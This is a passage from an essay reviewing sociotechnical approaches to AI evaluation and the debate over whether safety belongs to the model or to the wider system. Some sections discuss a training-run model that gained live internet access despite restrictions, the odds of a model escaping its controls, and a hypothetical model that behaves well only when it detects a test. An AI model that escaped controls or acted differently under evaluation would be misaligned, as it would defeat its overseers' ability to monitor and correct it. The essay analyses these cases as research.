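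The warning about reuse is the most interesting of the three because it extends the portability trap from tools to the tests used to evaluate them. Selbst and colleagues worried about tools that move from one setting to another, and benchmarks can be moved in the same way. Winogender and WinoBias, for example, are benchmarks for one specific task, working out which person a pronoun refers to. Developers now use them as general tests of bias, and the same pairing of gender with occupation has shaped bias tests for image generators. A system could do well on all of these and still treat people badly because of their religion, age or disability. Hate speech classifiers have a similar problem because their training data usually come from conversations between two people, not between a person and a chatbot.

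Weidinger and colleagues recommend reusing tests as a quick way to fill gaps, provided that evaluators check where a test came from and whether its original purpose fits the new one. They do not name the portability trap or any of the other abstraction traps.

The framework draws more on system safety, especially the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. Older safety engineering examined how each part of a process could fail and treated the combined results as an assessment of the whole. This suited industries that handled hazardous materials under tightly constrained conditions, but it suits software badly because people and software can interact in so many ways that an accident may happen even though no part has failed. For example, a chatbot might correctly state the adult dose of a medicine to a parent who has not mentioned that the patient is a child. If the parent follows the answer,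 the child may be harmed.

In their abstract, Weidinger and colleagues credit system safety with the insight that context determines whether a capability causes harm. They cite Leveson seven times and take from her their main argument for moving from components to systems. In the terms used earlier for fairness research, they borrow a definition and a warning from the 2019 paper but do not build on the traps.

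The acknowledgements list Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, among 22 people thanked for feedback and contributions, but do not specify what he contributed.

In the follow-up survey, Rauh and colleagues come a little closer to the original argument. They repeat the definition and the warning, and they also cite the 2019 paper when they describe a "widely held assumption" that evaluation "can be abstracted out of context". This assumption is nearly the abstraction error, applied to evaluation instead of fairness.

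*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), a paper on disagreement among the people who label training data, adopts the framework's three layers. It cites the DeepMind group for the view that AI systems are sociotechnical, although the group took its definition from Selbst and colleagues. A count of direct citations would miss this kind of influence, which is limited because only the definition carries over.

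### Measurement theory and the formalism trap

Measurement theory offers a rival answer to the formalism trap, the assumption that a formula can settle what fairness means. It deals with things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or trust. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied it to fairness in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Wallach and a larger group extended the approach in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025).

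An evaluator who follows this approach first states which version of a contested concept the test is about. The evaluator then chooses something observable to stand for the concept, a step called "operationalization". After measuring it, the evaluator checks whether the measure is valid by asking whether it looks plausible, covers the whole concept, and tracks that concept rather than a convenient substitute.

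Weidinger and colleagues, who cite Jacobs and Wallach, describe a measure that failed such a check. Researchers had tested language models for harmful stereotypes by measuring how strongly they associated certain pairs of words. A later study found that some of the pairs were innocuous, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could get a worse score for a harmless association. Coverage can also be too narrow. Of the 83 evaluations of representation harms in the 2023 survey, 17 percent dealt with links between binary gender and occupation, and few looked at traits such as religion or social class.

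Selbst and colleagues suggested treating each mathematical definition of fairness as an answer to some group's problem. Measurement theorists can agree, but they also ask the evaluator to state which conception of fairness a formula is meant to measure and to judge how well it does so. A formula can be a good or bad measure of that conception without capturing everything that fairness means. Writing the conception down also lets people who cannot follow the mathematics dispute it.

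A validity check cannot determine who should choose the conception being measured. A court could define fairness as equal false positive rates and measure those rates perfectly without giving defendants any say in the definition. Validity checks therefore only partly address the formalism trap. Weidinger and colleagues face the same problem with what counts as "safe enough", and they argue that such thresholds need a legitimate source, such as a democratic institution or a deliberation that includes the people affected.

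The two approaches are compatible in practice, and their proponents have worked together. Weidinger and Wallach co-wrote *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) with other researchers. The paper criticizes static benchmarks for problems of validity and also criticizes case-by-case alternatives.

### Field tests and maps

*Reality Check*, a 2025 position paper by Schwartz and colleagues, calls for new institutions to study what happens when people use AI. It distinguishes a system's immediate outputs, which benchmarks can measure, from "second-order effects" such as changes in how people work.

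They propose two main methods. In field testing, hundreds or thousands of people would use a system over several days or weeks while researchers recorded what they did and how they adapted. In red teaming, experts, members of the public or automated tools would try to make the system fail. Testing hubs staffed from universities, industry and civil society could run both. The field tests would take place in a protected, simulated environment, which keeps participants safe but lacks real pressures such as an employer's deadline.

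Schwartz and colleagues cite the 2019 paper three times. It is one of thirteen references for the claim that current methods make results hard to apply to the real world. It is one of four for the claim that static datasets and constrained tasks match real settings poorly, which is the point it fits best. It is also one of three for the idea that consulting outsiders can help prevent harms from becoming entrenched. For the term "socio-technical", they cite a 1951 study of British coal mining by Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth. Their proposals do not depend on the 2019 paper.

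The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar program, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Reva Schwartz, the first author of *Reality Check*, was also first author of ARIA's pilot plan and design document, both from 2024. While at NIST, she explained the motive in *Measuring safety in artificial intelligence*, an article from CASMI, a research center at Northwestern University: "we don't want to measure impacts in a box or a pipeline". ARIA clearly resembles what Selbst and colleagues recommended, and *Reality Check* cites them. This doesn't establish that NIST took the idea from them, since the older literature on sociotechnical systems could have led it to the same approach.

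The same caution applies to Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026), which tells policymakers that real-world safety always results from both technical design and broader social forces. danah boyd, one of the abstraction-traps paper's five authors, founded Data & Society, so the similarity is unsurprising, but the idea was widely held by 2026.

In *Measuring the Machine*, a University of Sydney doctoral thesis, Johnson (2026) directs evaluators' attention to their own role. Johnson's "sociotechnical mapping" is a way of drawing the people, institutions, measures and feedback loops around a system. One case is software that estimates house prices. Its estimates can influence what buyers pay, and those prices can then become data for later estimates.

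Applied to the design of an evaluation, the mapping has four steps:

1. Set out the worldview behind the evaluation.
2. State the main hypothesis and the values it assumes, and mark what is observable and what is not.
3. List the proxies, including how to score outputs, weight prompts and compare results.
4. Check validity, for instance by asking whether the results agree with other results and whether there are anomalies.

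A small experiment in the thesis shows why the third step matters. Johnson asked LaMDA, a Google language model, nearly equivalent questions about family that used the words "important", "not important" or "unimportant", and the answers differed. An evaluator who had used only one wording might have mistaken an effect of that wording for the model's values.

Johnson also complains that engineers who borrow from philosophy sometimes misapply sociotechnical theories or reduce ethical categories to checklists. The complaint partly applies to the work described here. Selbst and colleagues used the word "sociotechnical" when questioning whether a tool should exist at all, but a company can now use it to describe adding a user study to its benchmarks. The DeepMind framework uses the word less loosely, because its evaluations are meant to have real consequences, including delayed or cancelled deployments.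 For the systemic layer, it also suggests randomized trials, which could compare organizations that use an AI system with others that do not.

### A trial with novice biologists

Weidinger and colleagues sketched how each layer of evaluation might apply to dangerous biological information. At the capability layer, researchers test whether a model will output the information. The middle layer, human interaction, can add evidence of how much difficulty people have when they try to use it. At the systemic layer, researchers would model how a new biological hazard might spread.

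*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) is a study of the middle kind, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly change whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

A benchmark of the models' knowledge could not have shown what a beginner could do with it at a laboratory bench. The novices might have asked the wrong questions, misunderstood good advice or lacked the manual skill to follow it. Random assignment also let the trial compare them with people who did the same tasks without the models. That comparison measures the difference AI makes, which is what matters for safety and cannot be determined from a model's score alone.

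A trial of this size can miss a moderate effect, so "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference". If researchers split 153 people into two nearly equal groups and about half of each group completed a task, the completion rates would have to differ by roughly 16 percentage points to be significant under the usual statistical test.

The trial also used models from the middle of 2025. Developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones, so the trial is not evidence that current models would give a novice as little help.

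The trial is also not evidence that the 2019 paper changed safety research. It fits the human interaction layer well, but randomized trials are far older than either the layers or the traps. Showing influence would require a citation or some other sign of borrowing.

### The cost of slow studies

The trial also illustrates the most practical objection to sociotechnical evaluation, which is that it is slow. Recruiting people, training them and watching them work takes months, while developers release new models every few weeks. By the time a careful study appears, the model it examined may be obsolete. Developers can run a benchmark on every version of a model during training, but they cannot repeat an ethnography that often.

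Weidinger and colleagues accept a "realism trade-off" between the cost of an evaluation and the accuracy of its results. They propose running cheap tests often and saving expensive studies for where they matter most. Model developers would take the main responsibility for evaluating capabilities, companies that build applications would study their users, and governments and other outside groups would study effects on society. This spreads the cost, but it leaves the slowest work to organizations that may have less money and less access to the systems.

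Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that people see contextual work as slow and resource-intensive. They hope that staff at shared testing hubs will learn over time which activities are worth automating. This could make later studies cheaper, although the hubs would need funding first.

Some findings still apply after the model studied has been replaced. If people trust unlabeled images more when other images carry warnings, that may also hold for the next image generator, because it is a fact about people. The trial's result is less likely to last, because it depends on how good the models' advice was. Its tasks and procedure could still be reused with newer models, which would make a new trial easier to design.

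Slow studies can also make fast ones more informative. Weidinger and colleagues suggest this for environmental harm, where a detailed local study can show what a simple measure of energy use implies. In biology, several trials with different models might show which benchmark scores go with better performance by novices in the laboratory. Evaluators could then use those benchmarks as a rough guide between trials. They would have to repeat the trials occasionally, because a newer model that can watch a novice through a camera and correct mistakes might help far more than an older model with the same score.

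## Is safety a property of the model or of the wider system?

Fairness researchers and AI safety researchers both want to prevent harm from AI but have argued for years about which harms matter most. AI safety grew out of the fear that people could lose control of very capable systems, with human extinction as the worst case, while fairness research began with the harms that much simpler software was already causing in courts, banks and police departments. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two complaints that keep the fields apart. One is that speculative disasters draw money and talent away from people AI is hurting today. The other is that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to guide an engineer. *Big bang, low bar* answers the first complaint by arguing that the bar for taking a possible catastrophe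 seriously should be low.

The fields also look for danger at different stages. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines "downstream" safety as assessing a system in the setting where people use it, such as a self-driving car with its roads, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" safety concerns what a general model can do, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, before anyone has chosen a use for it. Selbst and colleagues took a downstream view of fairness, which other authors applied to AI safety.

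### The traps applied to AI safety

*AI Development for the Public Interest*, by McKane Andrus, Sarah Dean and three colleagues, takes the traps directly from the 2019 paper. They wanted to change how universities train graduate students in AI. They compare AI safety and fair-ML with "human-in-the-loop autonomy", their name for work on robots, self-driving cars and other automated systems that operate around people.

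In Andrus and colleagues' account, each field formed around one feared outcome. AI safety researchers fear extinction, so they forecast what AI will be able to do and work on "value alignment", making a system's objective match what people want. Fair-ML researchers fear inequality and respond with fairness criteria and ways to hold someone accountable. Researchers on human-in-the-loop autonomy fear accidents, so they might calculate every state a car could reach from its present one, then steer it so that it never crashes. Andrus and colleagues argue that each field refines its own tools without examining the idea of risk behind them.

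They regard all three fields as attempts to escape the framing trap. AI safety researchers question the objectives engineers give machines, and fair-ML researchers ask whom an accurate model harms. But the frame can still be too narrow. Treating loans and pretrial detention the same way ignores the differences between banks and courts, which is the portability trap. They cite aviation as an example of better practice, because aircraft designers have to know about flight-deck procedures and air traffic control.

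They think all three fields are likely to fall into the formalism trap. For example, formal work in AI safety often assumes perfectly rational agents. AI safety researchers do consider ripple effects, but only in a narrowly formal way. Similarly, research on self-driving cars usually models the cars' effect on traffic without asking whether such cars should dominate transport. Their example of solutionism is the EU's data protection law, which left requirements such as consent so vague that powerful companies could set the standards themselves.

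Most of these examples concern cars, loans and privacy. They show that the vocabulary of the traps fits AI safety, but none is a case where a trap led an AI safety researcher to a wrong result.

The more original part of the paper criticizes relying on the traps. Andrus and colleagues think researchers can skillfully avoid them and still put off dealing with the risk that matters. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by four of the same five authors, describes what looks like an example. Some AI safety researchers want a machine to treat human preferences as unknown and learn them by watching what people do. This includes people in the system being modeled, and the designer doesn't have to write any values into a formula, but it postpones deciding whose preferences should count when they conflict.

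Knowing the traps also does not teach anyone to anticipate a risk. Courses in law or STS can make students cautious, but Andrus and colleagues doubt that caution will enable them to foresee what is likely to go wrong. They propose clinical training modeled on legal and medical clinics. Graduate students would provide a real service to clients over a long period, under professors' supervision. They would learn where to draw the boundary of a technical system and how to explain that choice to the people it affects.

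The proposal from Andrus and colleagues is close to Vertesi's advice to work with an actual court. It suits work on fairness better than work on extinction risk, because defendants can visit a clinic and the victims of a future catastrophe cannot. Andrus and colleagues did not test the proposal and left its details to later work.

### Four axes of comparison

Dean and colleagues cite the 2019 paper once, as an example of the tools that science and technology studies (STS) scholars offer to designers. They then replace the traps with four "axes", or questions to ask of any field that builds AI.

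| Axis | AI safety | Fair-ML | Human-in-the-loop autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value: what makes a system good? | It learns what people want | It distributes outcomes by an accepted standard | People can control it precisely |
| Optimization: how does the design relate to the world? | It sets incentives that should produce the desired result | It classifies people at one moment | It calculates which states the system could reach |
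| Consensus: how do people agree on the risks? | Expert forecasts | Debate, including the people affected | Official certification |
| Failure: what protects people if the system falls short? | A design meant to be provably beneficial, with an off switch | A way to contest the result | A system that returns to a stable state |

Their worked example is consumer drones. An engineer who works on human-in-the-loop autonomy would try to guarantee that a drone never hits anyone and would look to the aviation regulator for a standard. A fair-ML researcher would worry about biased face recognition and might reject the use of drones for surveillance altogether. An AI safety researcher would try to forecast, before deployment, what large swarms might do if they misread human intentions.

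The consensus axis is the most relevant to whether safety resembles fairness. Dean and colleagues, who built on the traps, describe fairness as a subject of continual debate, but they say that engineers in human-in-the-loop autonomy work with "broadly agreed upon notions of physical safety". This difference makes the traps harder to apply to safety.

Roytburg and Miller's picture of AI safety is dated. They list "AI control", which means restricting what a model can do in case its aims are bad, among the field's current methods. But researchers who work on control already consider more than the model itself.

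### From fairness to safety, premise by premise

Written out, the step from fairness to safety looks like this:

1. Whether a tool is fair depends on the setting in which people use it.
2. Safety depends on the setting in the same way.
3. The same model can end up in many different settings.
4. Therefore no model is safe in itself.

Hedden's coin example casts doubt on the first premise, but the argument hardly depends on that premise. We can see that safety depends on the setting without taking any view of fairness. For example, a chatbot that gives the correct adult dose of a medicine is dangerous only if the patient is a child.

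The second premise is weaker than it looks because "depends" has two meanings. For Selbst and colleagues, the setting helps determine what "fair" means. In the medicine example, everyone agrees that poisoning a child is a harm, and the setting determines whether it happens. The claim of a category error relies on the first meaning. If safety depends on the setting only in the second sense, testing the model alone gives evidence about safety, but incomplete evidence, which is roughly what Weidinger and colleagues concluded.

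Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that the criteria for identifying safety risks in complex social settings are also contested, and that mathematics alone cannot settle them. This is the formalism trap applied to safety, though they draw on a wider STS literature. Their argument is right about many harms. A city's residents may disagree about whether face recognition makes their streets safer, since the answer depends partly on how much they fear the police. The argument is less convincing for an engineered epidemic.

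The argument that safety is a property of the wider system works best for models whose risk of causing serious harm depends on the setting, which include the chatbots and agents that people use now. When that risk barely changes between settings, safety is close to being a property of the model. For a spelling checker, the risk is near zero almost everywhere. For a system so capable and so hostile that no restrictions could hold it, the risk would be high everywhere.

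### Two essays against the narrow view

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known statement of this conclusion. They argue that a model may lack the information needed to tell whether a request is malicious. For example, a phishing email may be an ordinary request to open an attachment, and only the attachment is malicious. A model that writes the email has no access to the attachment, so it could avoid helping only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology.

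Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners. They argue that red teams should stop asking whether someone could misuse a model, since the answer is always yes, and should instead give early warning of what attackers are becoming able to do. They want outside groups to lead this work because a developer has little reason to look for a danger it cannot fix. They also want evaluators to measure marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what people could already do without it. The trial with novice biologists measured something similar.

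They limit most of this argument to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

The point about missing context is weaker now than when they made it, because an AI agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and sends the link has the context of the whole attack. The point would still apply if a criminal divided the work among several models.

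The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson took a broader view in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. According to a summary from Lazar's lab, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they opposed a narrow technical approach and wanted researchers to study AI's risks within the social systems around it. Their title suggests that they also ask who gets to define safety, beyond Narayanan and Kapoor's question of where to put the defenses. This brings them closer to what Selbst and colleagues wrote about defendants having no say in what fairness means.

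Narayanan and Kapoor never name the 2019 paper or its traps. Narayanan has co-written a textbook on fairness in machine learning, so he very likely knew the paper, but the argument about the unseen attachment comes from computer security and does not depend on it. It is unclear whether Lazar and Nelson drew on the paper. Their view resembles the paper's, but Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, a reading list that opens with their editorial, points out that safety engineers have long used sociotechnical approaches, so Lazar and Nelson could have reached their view without the paper.

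### What the analogy leaves out

People who agree on every fact about a risk score can still disagree about whether it is fair. They don't need to debate whether a deadly epidemic would be bad, or whether a machine that its operators cannot stop is a problem. For harms like these, an AI safety researcher can fairly say that it is clear what to prevent and that the hard part is technical.

People disagree again at the next step, when they have to decide how large a chance of catastrophe is acceptable, who may impose it on everyone else, and what to give up to reduce it. These political questions are about how much risk to accept, so a researcher can study whether a model can help build a weapon before anyone has answered them.

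The other objection concerns timing. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that many policy proposals ignore the realities of "safely creating powerful AI". The usual test under product safety rules is whether something is fit to sell, which comes too late if a system can do damage while its developers are still training it. Selbst and colleagues didn't have to consider this problem, because a risk score has no effect until a court adopts it.

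A model's aims make the objection stronger. Suppose training has given a model a goal its developers did not intend, and the model behaves well whenever it detects a test. Moving it to another company or country changes its opportunities but not its goal. It then seems natural to call the model itself dangerous, just as people call a virus dangerous even while it is in a freezer.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats the question as one about where to intervene, and argues that the best place is sometimes the model and sometimes the system or the setting. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that aligning models is not useless, so in practice the two sides differ mainly over how much effort to put into the model.

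### OpenAI's pause

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 is a good test of both positions. A research model that was supposed to train without access to the live internet gained limited access to it. OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

The AI safety side was right about the timing. No customer was using the model, so there were no users to interview and no effects on institutions to measure. A policy of examining AI only where the public uses it would have missed the problem.

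But the model was already in a setting made up of OpenAI's network, monitoring and staff. OpenAI had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The safety case covered both the model and its surroundings, and OpenAI traced the fault to its controls.

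The chance that a model escapes its restrictions during a training run depends on both the model and the restrictions. It equals *a* × *g*, where *a* is the chance that the model tries to get around them and *g* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If *a* is 1 in 100 and *g* is 1 in 50, the chance of an escape is 1 in 5,000. Halving either number halves the risk, so better training and better restrictions are equally useful here. Testing the model in isolation could at best estimate *a*.

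The calculation also illustrates the best argument for the AI safety side, which is that the protection a setting provides against a capable agent depends partly on the agent. The value of *g* depends on the model as well as the network, because a more capable model may find gaps that its predecessor missed. If a new model raises *g* to 1 in 5, the risk becomes 1 in 500 even though nobody has changed the restrictions. By contrast, a risk score does not look for a way around a judge who ignores it.

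OpenAI's response covered both the model and its surroundings. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, states that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate protections for research, staff use and public release. It combines alignment, which changes the model, with sandboxing, blocking and monitoring, which mostly don't.

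This approach to safety is sociotechnical, although OpenAI doesn't call it that. It is not evidence that the 2019 paper influenced the company, which took the idea of a safety case from other safety-critical industries, mentioning aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI also drew the boundary around its own operations and wrote the argument itself, so the people who would bear the risk had no more say than the defendants in Selbst and colleagues' example.

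### Attempts to join the fields

Several groups have tried to bring the two sides together. Weidinger and colleagues offered their three layers of evaluation as a shared framework. A bias researcher and a biosecurity researcher can use it to describe their tests in the same terms, but it doesn't determine which tests deserve funding.

Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a two-day meeting at Stanford in November 2023 between AI safety researchers and fairness researchers. Lazar, one of the organizers, concluded that setting goals such as "safety" requires both deep technical work and an understanding of incentives and power. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and would judge all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits. Work on bias and privacy would then be part of AI safety, not a rival to it.

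*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest link back to the traps. It cites Selbst, alongside Lazar and Nelson, when it describes AI systems as parts of larger sociotechnical systems. Curtis and Iyer's co-authors include established AI safety researchers such as Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, as well as Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote both 2021 papers on the three fields.

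Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together, which such meetings and agendas do not show. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. After labelling each paper as safety, ethics or mixed by its keywords, and each author by their papers, they mapped who had written with whom. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Within five co-author links, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics author pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

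The divide between safety and ethics researchers is real, but the headline figure of 83 percent makes it look deeper than it is. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' were with their own side. That means about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one across the divide, so 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83 percent, were within one side. The three figures therefore match if the calculation leaves out everyone with a mixed record, who made up 51 percent of the 4,564 authors in the network.

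Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. Shuffling the labels only lowered the figure to 86.4 percent, so most of this dependence comes from the network as a whole rather than the divide. Their analysis did not count citations, and researchers can use each other's work without writing papers together.

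One of their remedies is a shared benchmark, which might require a model to resist attempts to break its safeguards and also satisfy a formula for fairness between groups. Selbst and colleagues would probably object, because this benchmark would define fairness by a formula and measure it on the model alone. They also propose exchanging methods. Fairness auditors could use AI safety researchers' techniques for examining a model's internal workings, and AI safety researchers could use participatory design to find out which values people want a system to follow.
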